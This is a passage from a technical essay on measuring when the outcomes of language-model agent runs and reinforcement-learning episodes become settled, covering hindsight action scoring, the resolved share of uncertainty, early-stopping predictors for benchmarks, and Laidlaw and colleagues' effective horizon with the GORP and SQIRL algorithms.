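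The usefulness scores from a decision model called JEV depend heavily on how much of the run it is given. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet but put it in cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the history up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and going to the microwave 0.23. With the environment's response to the placement included, the placement's score rose to 0.90. With the whole run included, the placement's score fell to 0.60 and the score for going to the microwave rose to 0.50.

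JEV makes the same mistake when it acts. It completed 71% of tasks whose two subgoals could be done in any order, but only 15% of tasks where one subgoal had to come first. Its estimates from the history alone are therefore least reliable when choosing a good action requires some lookahead.

A model that sees the whole run can often infer whether it succeeded, so when asked for the probability of success, it gives nearly the same answer for every action. Within a run, actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than useless ones. The difference was 0.36 when the model was asked whether the action had helped. That question works better when the model sees the whole run, but the answer is no longer an estimate of $Q$.

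A small model trained on these hindsight scores and the final outcome reached a success rate of 82.9% on ALFWorld. Training on the outcome alone gave 72.8%, a figure Liu, Zhu and colleagues took from an earlier paper. When the scores instead estimated the probability of success, the success rate was 79.0% with scores based only on the history and 69.3% with scores based on the whole run.

Using a model to score every action of the 19,200 training runs cost about $30. By contrast, running 64 rollouts after each action of a single 30-step run takes as many steps as about 930 full runs. Even if a model's scores are too crude to replace rollouts, they could help decide where to run them.

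### When a failure has several causes

Even an experiment with a control may find several steps in the same failed run where replacing the action leads to success. Suppose the agent in the backup task can list the tables at step 9. Among runs that restore the incomplete backup, 90% succeed if the agent lists the tables, because this usually reveals the problem in time, and 5% succeed if it doesn't. The agent picks each backup half the time and lists the tables half the time. Suppose that in one failed run, it picked the incomplete backup and didn't list the tables.

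Choosing the complete backup at step 2 would have given a 95% chance of success, and running the check at step 9 would have given 90%. Either replacement would very likely have rescued the run, so neither step is the only cause. Nothing broke at step 9, but a late replacement can rescue a run by repairing an earlier mistake, so the step that passes the test may come long after that mistake.

Measuring $V$ along the run doesn't determine which step was more to blame. $V$ is 0.71 at the start, 0.48 after the agent picks the wrong backup and 0.05 after it skips the check. The larger drop comes when the agent skips the check, but only because the policy often runs it. If the policy rarely ran the check, most of the drop would come when the agent picks the wrong backup.

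A test that replaces one step can also miss a cause. Suppose the agent picked the incomplete backup at step 2 and wrote the wrong password into a settings file at step 5, and either mistake alone is enough to make the run fail. Replacing step 5 doesn't help, because the backup is still incomplete. But when step 2 is replaced, the agent also redoes every later step, so it may get the password right. If it gets the password wrong in 20% of runs, about 76% of the rollouts succeed, and the test identifies only the backup as a cause.

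If the agent gets the password wrong every time, neither replacement alone makes the run succeed, so the test finds no critical step. The test would have to replace both steps at once. A 50-step run with five alternatives at each step has about 30,600 such pairs of replacements.

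## How early success is settled

A list of the steps that changed the chance of success doesn't show how early the outcome became predictable. If success usually depends on the first few actions, researchers can stop hopeless runs early and save most of the compute they would have used, but if it depends on the last few, stopping early throws away runs that could still have succeeded.

### The settling point of a run

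Let $V_t$ be the success probability after $t$ steps, and $V_0$ the success probability before the first step. The settling point of a run is the first step after which $V$ stays within a margin $\epsilon$ of either 0 or 1:

$$s = \min\{t : V_u \leq \epsilon \text{ for all } u \geq t, \text{ or } V_u \geq 1-\epsilon \text{ for all } u \geq t\}.$$

Every run has a settling point, because $V$ equals the score of 0 or 1 once the run is over. But one can only find it after the run ends, since $V$ may leave the margin again before then. For example, one in 20 runs at $V = 0.05$ succeeds.

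Sampling noise tends to make the measured settling point too late. Suppose $V$ stays at 0.95 for the last 40 steps of a run and the margin is 0.1. With 64 rollouts per estimate, each estimate has a 4% chance of falling below 0.9. In about 80% of such runs, at least one of the 40 estimates falls below 0.9, and the run seems to settle later than it did. Counting only two consecutive estimates outside the margin lowers the share of runs affected to about 6%.

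Settling points also differ between runs of the same task. In the invented checklist example, the outcome of a successful run is settled before the run starts, while the outcome of a failed run is settled at the slip. We need a measure that covers all of a task's runs to describe the task itself.

### The resolved share of uncertainty

Such a measure follows from the fact that $V$ does not drift on average if the policy that produces the runs also produces the rollouts. The effects of the agent's action and of the environment's reply each average to zero, as described earlier, so

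$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid h] = V_t,$$

where $h$ is the run so far.

The mean of $V_t$ over all runs of a task therefore stays at $V_0$, and only the spread changes. At the start, every run has the same value and the variance is zero. At the end, every run has a value of 0 or 1 and the variance is $V_0(1-V_0)$. In between, this total splits into two parts:

$$V_0(1-V_0) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(V_t)}_{\text{resolved}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V_t(1-V_t)]}_{\text{still open}}.$$

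The resolved share after $t$ steps is

$$S_t = \frac{\text{Var}(V_t)}{V_0(1-V_0)}.$$

Suppose the first step moves $V$ from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The variance of $V$ after that step is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the total variance is 0.25, so the first step resolves 64% of the uncertainty. The share is undefined when $V_0$ is 0 or 1, because the total variance is then zero.

$S_t$ never falls as a run goes on. Because changes in $V$ at different steps are uncorrelated, the variance is the sum of the average squared changes:

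$$\text{Var}(V_t) = \sum_{u=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[(V_u - V_{u-1})^2\right].$$

A change of 0.2 therefore counts four times as much as a change of 0.1, and a few steps with large changes can outweigh hundreds with small ones.

| Steps taken | Checklist | Choice of backup | Combination lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% | practically 0% |
| 9 | 90% | at least 81% | 10% |
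| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The checklist resolves almost evenly, even though its successful runs count as settled from the start. On the lock, nine in ten random attempts are certain to fail after the first digit, yet that digit resolves almost nothing, because their $V$ falls only from one in ten billion to zero. When success is very rare, the resolved share mostly depends on when the few successful runs become distinguishable from the rest.

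There is a second way to calculate $S_t$. It equals the difference between the mean $V_t$ of the successful runs and that of the failed runs:

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid R = 1] - \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid R = 0].$$

In the example, 90% of the successful runs had a 0.9 chance of success after the first step and 10% had a 0.1 chance, for a mean of 0.82. The mean for the failed runs is 0.18, so the difference is again 0.64.

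### Removing the sampling noise

Estimates of $V_t$ vary more than $V_t$ does, so the first formula exaggerates the resolved share. With $N$ rollouts per prefix, the uncorrected share averages

$$S_{\text{raw}} = S_t + \frac{1 - S_t}{N}.$$

With eight rollouts, a step that does nothing seems to resolve 12.5% of the uncertainty, and the 64% in the example becomes 68.5%. Solving for $S_t$ gives the correction:

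$$\hat S_t = \frac{N S_{\text{raw}} - 1}{N - 1}.$$

Some corrected values will be slightly negative by chance. Rounding these up to zero before averaging over tasks brings back part of the bias.

The second formula needs no correction, even with a single rollout per prefix, because rollout errors average out within each group of runs. In the example, 400 runs with one extra rollout after the first step would estimate the resolved share with a standard error of about 0.04. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add runs than to take many rollouts from each, whereas finding the pivotal step of a particular run calls for many rollouts from that run.

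Because $V$ should not drift on average, researchers can also use its mean to check the experiment. If the mean estimate over all runs falls steadily from $V_0$, something is wrong with the rollouts, such as the faulty replay described earlier. The check only works if the researchers keep every run, since $V$ rises on average over the successful ones.

### Late jumps in mathematical reasoning

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured $V$, which they call the potential, along solutions to the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. They sampled 128 solutions per question from each of six models, kept the correct ones and left out questions that a model always solved. They divided each remaining solution into 20 chunks and estimated $V$ along it with 128 rollouts per point.

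$V$ has to rise somewhere in a correct solution, and the rise was often abrupt. In 36% to 62% of the solutions, depending on the model, a single chunk raised it by at least 40 percentage points. That is more than six standard errors, so sampling noise explains few of these jumps. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in a few places, which fits the earlier evidence on pivotal tokens.

Some solutions settled only at the very end. At the second-to-last point, $V$ was still below 0.05 in 20% of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% from Qwen2.5-7B and none from Qwen3-32B. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all these late jumps to guessing. In one case, after a long, unsuccessful line of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B gave the correct answer, 80, but wrote that its reasoning did not support it. On MATH-500, which has easier questions, late jumps occurred in less than 2% of correct solutions.

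These guesses can make up a large share of the correct solutions even though each was unlikely to work. If a model can only guess on a question and is right 2% of the time, all of its correct solutions to that question will have a late jump.

$V$ can also fall during a run that eventually succeeds. In a problem about the dimensions of a box, Qwen2.5-7B first set up the equations correctly, which raised $V$. It then tried an inequality that gives no tight bound here, and $V$ dropped sharply. $V$ rose again when the model identified a symmetry and found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from simple arithmetic that the model tends to get wrong, so success was still uncertain after the hard steps.

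Only 15% to 45% of the AIME curves never fell by more than 10 points between neighbouring cuts. Bachmann and colleagues find this surprising because they prove that $V$ rises on average over correct solutions, but many individual curves can fall while the average rises. In the 64% example, one in ten successful runs starts by dropping from 0.5 to 0.1. Noise adds more falls. At $V = 0.5$, a drop of more than 10 points between two estimates has about a 6% chance of occurring, and each curve has 19 comparisons.

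Sampling several candidate chunks at each stage and keeping the one with the highest estimated $V$ could produce a much steadier rise. Those solutions come from a better policy than the original, because the selection adds a search the model does not do by itself.

They also gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of solutions by Qwen3-32B. The first 20% of a solution was enough to markedly improve the small model's accuracy on AIME 2025. The early part of a solution therefore often contains something useful, at least to a weaker model. It may have barely changed Qwen3-32B's own chance of success, if that model would nearly always have found the same idea.

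### An influential first step and an unimportant first token

Two findings about the start of a solution seem to contradict each other. Liao, Chen and colleagues report in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step has a disproportionate influence on the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that the first token makes almost no difference to correctness.

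Liao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 60 AIME questions and kept the 38 questions that had both correct and incorrect solutions. They split the reasoning into steps at words that signal a change of approach. To classify the first step, they stopped the reasoning after it, had the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the correct one. They then looked at how the full solution ended.

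| Share of solutions that are correct | Final accuracy, first step right | Final accuracy, first step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| Above 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| All 38 questions | 79.7% | 39.7% |

The 40-point difference is large and persists among questions of similar difficulty. But given these two accuracies, whether the first step is right explains at most about 17% of the variance in final correctness. The full text of the first step may explain more, since some wrong first steps are easier to correct than others.

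The comparison is also observational, so Liao and colleagues tested the effect by altering the first step. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as a new first step. In a second version, they also changed any remaining mention of the correct value by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. Changing the value lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 100% to 85.8%. A wrong start can therefore cause failure, particularly in a small model. However, a nearly complete solution with one wrong number is probably more misleading than most first steps a model writes itself.

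In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, researchers forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, then let it continue normally. On GSM8K's grade-school questions, its accuracy was 87.69% with the most probable token and 85.41% with the 20th, although the model would choose the 20th only about once in 77,000 attempts. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the largest difference between the first and the 20th was 6.3 points. The one clear exception was the base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction tuning, where accuracy fell from 70.01% to 55.30%.

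These are averages over many questions, so a token that helps on some and hurts on others could still look harmless. GSM8K is also easy for most of these models. On the harder BigMath questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 31.04% to 25.38%, a loss of nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

The two results are compatible because they concern different amounts of text. The first token is typically a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", after which the model can still choose any method. Liao and colleagues' first step is long enough to contain a method and often a complete answer. Since the resolved share adds up over tokens, it can be close to zero after the first token and substantial by the end of the first step. The model usually chooses its approach between those two points, and sentences stating a plan were among the more influential in the resampling experiments.

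If every alternative first token lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, the choice of first token would resolve only about 0.1% of the uncertainty about success on GSM8K. The choice still affects the rest of the text, since solutions that started with different tokens differed more in meaning than ordinary samples did, even with the first token removed. Evidence that a choice changes the text therefore doesn't show that it changes the chance of success, and the same applies to agents.

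### Where repeated runs of an agent diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same software issues. With one simple set of tools, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically differed by the fifth token, or by the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median first difference was at token 9 at its usual temperature and token 32 at temperature 0.

Two Qwen3-32B runs on an issue in the web framework Django were identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the agent then wrote that it would search for a particular class, and searched a single file. In the second, it wrote that it would check the source code, and searched a whole directory. The first agent put its new method in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a small difference in wording that grew into a different strategy.

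That may be right, but one result on each side isn't enough to tell when the outcome was settled, as with the branch points between successful and failed runs. The decisive moment could have been the choice of search or the edit many steps later.

Repeated runs show that many outcomes were undecided at the start. With the R2E-Gym tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of issues at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So on about 37% of the issues, five attempts would include both a success and a failure. The resolved share is most useful for issues like these.

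### Predicting the result before the end

If a run's outcome is settled early, the first part of the run should be enough to predict it. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EarlyEval* to make benchmarks cheaper. They trained two small predictors, one for success and one for failure, on other agents' runs. These use counts of actions and errors, the text so far and, where available, the reference solution. During a new run, the predictors estimate both probabilities after every step, and the run stops once either probability reaches a threshold.

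On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.95 stopped 34.8% of runs early, and the predicted outcome was correct for 95.0% of them. This saved 26% of all steps, so if the stopped runs were of average length, they stopped about a quarter of the way through on average. The measured success rate of each agent changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

An example from the study shows why this can work. An agent had to correct the slashes in a file path. It reproduced the bug by step 20, made its only change to source code at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An observer with the reference solution could have predicted success at step 23. $V$ had probably settled by then too, although the agent might still have broken its fix.

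Failure was easier to predict than success on the other two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools, a threshold of 0.90 stopped 27.6% of runs as predicted failures, and 96.6% of those predictions were correct. It stopped no runs as predicted successes. One possible explanation is that hopeless runs become recognisable earlier than successful ones. Another is that nearly every agent fails some tasks, so failure on them would be predictable before the run began.

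### Task difficulty

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have $V_0 = 0.9$ and the other half have $V_0 = 0.1$. A predictor that recognises the task can guess its usual outcome and be right 90% of the time before the agent takes a step. If we pooled all the runs as though they came from one task, the resolved share would be 64% at step zero, the same as in the earlier example, even though no action has resolved anything. We therefore have to calculate the resolved share separately for each task and then average the results.

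Real benchmarks can be even more lopsided. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, which require searching for documents. It answered 64 questions correctly every time and 23 incorrectly every time. Predicting each question's usual result would be correct for at least 93% of the runs.

The same effect may explain a correlation reported in Liao and colleagues' study. Over all questions, the correlation between the correctness of the first step and of the final answer is 0.60, but the accuracies for the 38 mixed questions imply a correlation of at most 0.41. The difference presumably comes from questions that the model always or never solves.

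*EarlyEval* is exposed to this problem because Shi and colleagues held out agents but not tasks, so the predictors had already been fitted to other agents' results on the same issues when they were used to predict a new agent's results. Removing the task description barely changed the results, which is some reassurance, but file names in the agent's commands and properties of the reference solution can also identify the issue. When Shi and colleagues instead removed all the behavioural features, such as counts of edits and errors, the predictors still stopped 23.4% of runs with 94.7% accuracy. With the full set of features, they stopped one and a half times as many runs, so behaviour does seem to add information. Recognising a hard task is a legitimate way to save money on benchmarking, but it doesn't show when the agent's own choices settled the result.

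*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) came closer to measuring this. It used only tasks that had produced both successes and failures in ten trial runs, and tested its predictor on tasks outside the training set. The predictor receives a few complete runs of the same task, including both successes and failures. It converts actions and replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then checks whether the unfinished run is closer to the successes or the failures.

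With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the method stopped 45% of runs early on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 84% of its predictions for those runs were correct. On BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions, it stopped 37% of runs with 90% accuracy. Stopping early saved 20% of all steps on Tau2-Bench and 16% on BFCLv3, so each stopped run saved a little under half the steps of an average run. On AgentClinic, which simulates medical diagnosis, predictions from unfinished runs were close to chance at every threshold.

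These results give a rough lower limit on the resolved share. Suppose $V_0$ is 0.5 and the predictor is correct for 84% of the runs it stops, whether it predicts success or failure. If it stops 45% of runs and provides no information about the others, the stopped runs account for $0.45 \times 0.34^2 / 0.25$, or about 21% of the uncertainty. The true share could be much higher, since a predictor may miss differences that rollouts would reveal. Poor predictions on AgentClinic therefore don't prove that its outcomes settle late.

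Task difficulty could still inflate the accuracy. A task with $V_0 = 0.9$ has a 65% chance of producing mixed results in ten runs, and always predicting success on it would be right 90% of the time. Gill and colleagues avoid this for complete runs by measuring how often a success gets a higher score than a failure of the same task. This happened 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is 50%. Because a complete run includes its ending, the same comparison after each quarter of the run would show more clearly how early the difference appears.

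Stopping too readily can also lower the final success rate. When Gill and colleagues used their predictor while training Qwen3-8B, one setting cut computation by 47.3%, and the final success rate was 31.9% instead of 35.0%. A setting that stopped more readily cut computation by 63.0%, but the success rate fell to 28.3%.

### Stable behaviour and wrong answers

An agent can also become consistent early without being right. Bachmann and colleagues measured consistency with a variant of $V$ that counts how many rollouts reach the same answer as the original solution, whether or not it is correct. Wrong solutions were often as stable as correct ones. If 95% of rollouts give the same wrong answer, both the answer and the failure are settled. But $V$ can be near zero while the rollouts give many different wrong answers, so a settled failure doesn't imply a settled answer.

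Mehta and Datta looked for early consistency inside the model by comparing its activations at the same step of repeated runs. On questions where the activations were more alike at the fourth step, the runs later varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Much of this was because the agents had often retrieved the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better, and once the researchers accounted for it, the activations added nothing significant. The relationship between activation similarity and variation in length was also absent on the harder questions.

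The similarity of the activations did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 on those where it kept giving a wrong answer. Repeated wrong answers do not by themselves show that the agent committed to an answer too soon, because if it fails a question in all ten runs, its chance of success was probably low before the first step. Showing that it committed too soon would require finding a point where $V$ was still substantial and an action after which it dropped.

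Mehta and Datta also told the agent, at the third step, to commit to a strategy. Run lengths varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%.

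## The effective horizon in reinforcement learning

The effective horizon measures how hard it is to find the right actions, whereas the settling point describes when the outcome of a run became predictable. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the effective horizon in 2023 to explain why deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, masters some games quickly and never learns others.

Earlier theory couldn't explain why PPO, which explores largely at random, solves many games as quickly as it does. If an agent has $A$ actions to choose from at each of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences, and in the worst case any algorithm has to try about half of them. For a 50-step game with three actions, that takes about $10^{25}$ steps of play, yet PPO solves many games of this kind in under five million.

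### The GORP algorithm

The effective horizon is based on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It assumes a deterministic environment, so it can return to the middle of an episode by replaying the earlier actions. GORP has two settings, the search depth $k$ and the number of rollouts $m$. To choose the action for step $i$, it does the following:

1. List every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. There are $A^k$ of them.
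2. For each sequence, play $m$ episodes from the start. Each episode repeats the actions already chosen for steps 1 to $i-1$, then follows the sequence, then acts at random until the end.
3. Average the total reward from step $i$ onwards over the $m$ episodes.
4. Take the sequence with the highest average, keep its first action for step $i$ and discard the rest.
5. Move on to step $i+1$.

GORP discards the rest of the winning sequence because at the next step it can look one action further ahead.

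GORP makes $T$ decisions. For each decision, it tests $A^k$ sequences, running $m$ episodes of $T$ steps per sequence, so it uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total.

### When random play misleads

Random play can help to find the best action because a random walker that starts near a goal reaches it more often than one that starts far away. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves a version of this for a row of five cells with a single goal, where the value of random play never rises with distance from the goal. An agent that always moves towards higher values will therefore walk to the goal, even though the values come from a random policy.

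Random play can also favor the wrong action. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a mountain race in which the agent first chooses between a ridge and a forest. The ridge path later forks, with one branch leading to the finish and the other ending in a chasm. Both branches of the forest path reach the finish, but more slowly, and the agent then gets the reward only 75% of the time. With random choices at the fork, the ridge is worth 0.50 and the forest 0.75, so GORP with $k=1$ picks the forest. With $k=2$, it tries each ridge branch separately, finds one that always succeeds, and correctly picks the ridge.

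We can define the required depth by starting with the base policy's action values and improving them one step at a time:

$$Q^1 = Q^b, \qquad Q^{i+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^i(f(s,a), a').$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Each improvement is a step of Q-value iteration (QVI). The result, $Q^k(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$, makes the best possible choices for the next $k-1$ steps, and then follows the base policy.

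An environment is *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^k$ is optimal:

$$\pi_t(s) \in \arg\max_a Q_t^k(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, t \quad \Longrightarrow \quad J(\pi) = J^*,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $J^*$ is the highest possible. The mountain race is 2-QVI-solvable but not 1-QVI-solvable.

If $k$ is too small, more rollouts don't help, because even accurate estimates rank the best action below another. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the required $k$ can be as large as $T$ by adding a distracting reward to what is essentially the combination lock. Suppose that one wrong first digit immediately gives a reward of 0.75, while opening the lock gives 1. With $k=9$, the correct first digit has a value of only 0.1, because the agent has to guess the last digit. GORP therefore chooses the wrong first digit unless it searches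 all ten digits.

### Search and rollouts in one number

Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP, at depth $k$, has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. If no number is enough, $m_k$ is infinite. The effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k H_k, \qquad H_k = k + \log_A m_k.$$

The logarithm converts rollouts into an equivalent number of search steps. Multiplying the rollouts by $A$ costs as much as searching one action deeper, so each adds 1 to $H$. Substituting this into the cost of GORP gives

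$$T^2 A^k m_k = T^2 A^{k + \log_A m_k} = T^2 A^H$$

at the best choice of $k$. The worst case is exponential in $T$, while this cost is exponential only in $H$. No algorithm can do much better in general. For any algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment with an effective horizon of at most $H$ that takes on the order of $T^2A^H/H$ steps.

The minimum over $k$ matters because the smallest depth that works in principle may need more rollouts than a larger one. Suppose the forest path in the mountain race succeeds 49% of the time instead of 75%. Random play now ranks the ridge first, but only by 0.50 to 0.49. With $k=1$, GORP would need about 13,500 rollouts of each path to choose the ridge 95% of the time. With $k=2$, six rollouts of each of the four sequences are enough.

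The required number of rollouts depends mainly on the action gap. For a k-QVI-solvable environment without negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H_k \leq k + \max_{t,s,a} \log_A \frac{Q_t^k(s,a)\, V_t^*(s)}{\Delta_t^k(s)^2} + \log_A\big(6 \log(2TA^k)\big).$$

$V_t^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$, and $\Delta_t^k(s)$ is the action gap at that state, computed from $Q^k$. The maximum is over the states that an optimal policy can visit. The numerator bounds the variance of the returns, and the denominator is the square of the gap that the rollouts have to detect. Halving the gap alone therefore quadruples the number of rollouts needed and adds $\log_A 4$ to the bound. The last term is usually small.

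### Delay and partial credit

Laidlaw and colleagues work through four examples, three of which we can translate into ten-wheel locks with ten digits per wheel.

The paper's first example works like the ordinary combination lock. The value of the correct first action and the action gap are both $1/A^{T-1}$, so the fraction in the bound is $A^{T-1}$ and $H$ is about $1 + (T-1) = T$. On the ten-wheel lock, GORP needs roughly 600 million rollouts per candidate digit, so $H$ is about 9.8.

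Now suppose the lock gives one point for each correct digit up to the first mistake. One rollout after each possible digit is enough, because the correct digit earns at least one point and the others earn none. With $k=1$ and $m=1$, $H$ is 1, and GORP opens the lock in $10^2 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ steps.

In the next example, the lock gives the same points, but all at the end. Each rollout has the same total as before, so the averages don't change and $H$ is still 1.

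The ordinary lock and the lock with delayed points both give no reward until the last step, yet the ordinary lock needs billions of rollouts while the other needs a hundred. Delay alone, like the choice of backup, doesn't require deep search. The ordinary lock is hard because it gives the same reward for nine correct digits as for none, whereas the delayed points reflect how good the early digits were. Delay can still make rollouts noisier if many later events also affect the total.

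The *effective planning window*, $W$, is an older kind of measure that does not capture this distinction. It is the number of steps one has to search if one ignores all rewards after the search ends. Its formula is the same as the one for $k$, except that $Q^1$ is the immediate reward instead of the value of random play. Awarding the points at the end raises $W$ from 1 to 10.

| Ten-wheel lock | Depth $k$ needed in principle | Planning window $W$ | Effective horizon $H$ |
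|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for the full combination | 1 | 10 | about 9.8 |
| Pays a point per correct digit at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays the same points at the end | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Pays 0.75 for one wrong first digit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last of the four examples is the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that $H$ is at most 10.2. Freeway is 1-QVI-solvable, so a player has to search only one move ahead, not ten. The other 9.2 represents the rollouts, about 24,500 for each action. The resulting total is about 180 million steps, far below the worst case of $10^{25}$. PPO and DQN (a standard algorithm that learns action values) needed far fewer, each solving the game in under 1.5 million steps.

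### Tasks with a single goal

Many tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a task is 1-QVI-solvable if the environment is deterministic and the base policy gives every action a nonzero probability. An action has a positive value if the goal is still reachable after it and a value of zero if it isn't, so picking the action with the highest value never makes a reachable goal unreachable.

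Both conditions matter. The policy that always gets the fourth digit of a lock wrong assigns the correct action zero probability, so $k$ was 4. In the mountain race, the result of taking the forest path depends partly on luck, so an action can have the highest value under random play without being the best.

When both conditions hold, the difficulty comes entirely from the number of rollouts. If $p$ is the lowest chance of success after any action that leaves the goal reachable, then

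$$H \leq 1 + \log_A \frac{\log(2T)}{p}.$$

In one small gridworld, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 100 steps to reach a green square. Here $p$ is about 0.00137, so $H$ is at most about 8.5. A more careful calculation lowers this to 1.64, which reduces the estimated number of samples GORP needs by a factor of about 1,900. The simple bound is loose because it depends on the worst state an optimal policy could visit, even if GORP almost never gets there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the more careful calculation in their experiments.

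### The BRIDGE experiments

To test whether $H$ predicts real training, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments in which they could calculate $H$. The set has 67 environments based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid. For each environment, a program visited every reachable state, tens of millions in the largest, and recorded where each action led and the reward it gave. They used these records to calculate the value of random play exactly instead of sampling it.

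They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. In most of the Atari games the agent acted only twice a second, so 50 steps of Freeway cover 25 seconds of play.

Choosing the action with the highest value under random play was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. Laidlaw and colleagues then gave PPO five million steps to find an optimal policy in each environment:

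| Greedy choice on random-policy values | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where the greedy choice was optimal and 29% of the others. Predicting PPO's success from this property alone would be right in 116 cases, or 75%. The property does not measure the size of the action gap, which may explain some of the 24 failures in environments where the greedy choice was optimal. A few steps of lookahead on the random-policy values also solved the 15 environments where PPO succeeded even though the greedy choice was not optimal.

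The main test compared several formulas' predictions with the number of steps that PPO and DQN took. In the table below, the error factor is how many times larger or smaller a formula's prediction was than PPO's result in the median environment.

| Prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Error factor, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about $TA^T/2$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
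| Random play until it has tried every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| Systematic exploration of all $S$ states, $SAT$ | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Effective planning window, $T^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon, $T^2A^H$ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| Steps taken by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon $H$ ranked the environments most accurately, and it predicted PPO's results slightly better than DQN's results did. The worst-case formula also uses $T$ and $A$ but has a correlation of only 0.24, so the difficulty of long games with many actions doesn't fully explain the effective horizon's accuracy. The effective planning window $W$ is also a fairly good predictor, but it greatly overestimates the number of samples needed because it ignores the information rollouts provide about later rewards. $H$ was smaller than $W$ in 82% of the environments.

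The correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved, 95 for PPO and 117 for DQN. In a test over all 155 environments, a cut-off on the effective-horizon formula predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed, compared with 75% for the planning window. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each formula afterwards, so both figures are somewhat inflated.

Unlike GORP, PPO does not try every action and count the results, so it isn't obvious why an analysis of GORP should apply to it. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this with two variants of GORP. One learns by a simple policy gradient, the kind of update PPO developed from, and the other learns action values much as DQN does. They prove bounds on the number of samples both variants need, in terms of the same action gaps. GORP itself also works surprisingly well, finding an optimal policy in fewer steps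 than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE environments.

The predictions were worse for reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress such as opening a door or moving towards the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the planning window. The predictions from $H$ were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, whereas predicting no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. These figures show that the effective horizon gives some indication of where shaping helps, but not by how much, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as accurate here.

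### Random environments and SQIRL

GORP relies on returning to exactly the same state, so it breaks down when the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced its averages with predictions from a neural network. Their algorithm, shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning (SQIRL), learns what to do at step $i$ as follows:

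1. Play $m$ episodes, using the policies already learned for the earlier steps and random actions from step $i$ onwards.
2. Train a network to predict the remaining reward from the state and action at step $i+k-1$. This estimates the value of random play, $Q^1$.
3. Work back to step $i$ in $k-1$ rounds. In each round, train the network to predict the immediate reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state.
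4. From now on, choose the action with the highest predicted value at step $i$. Then move on to the next step.

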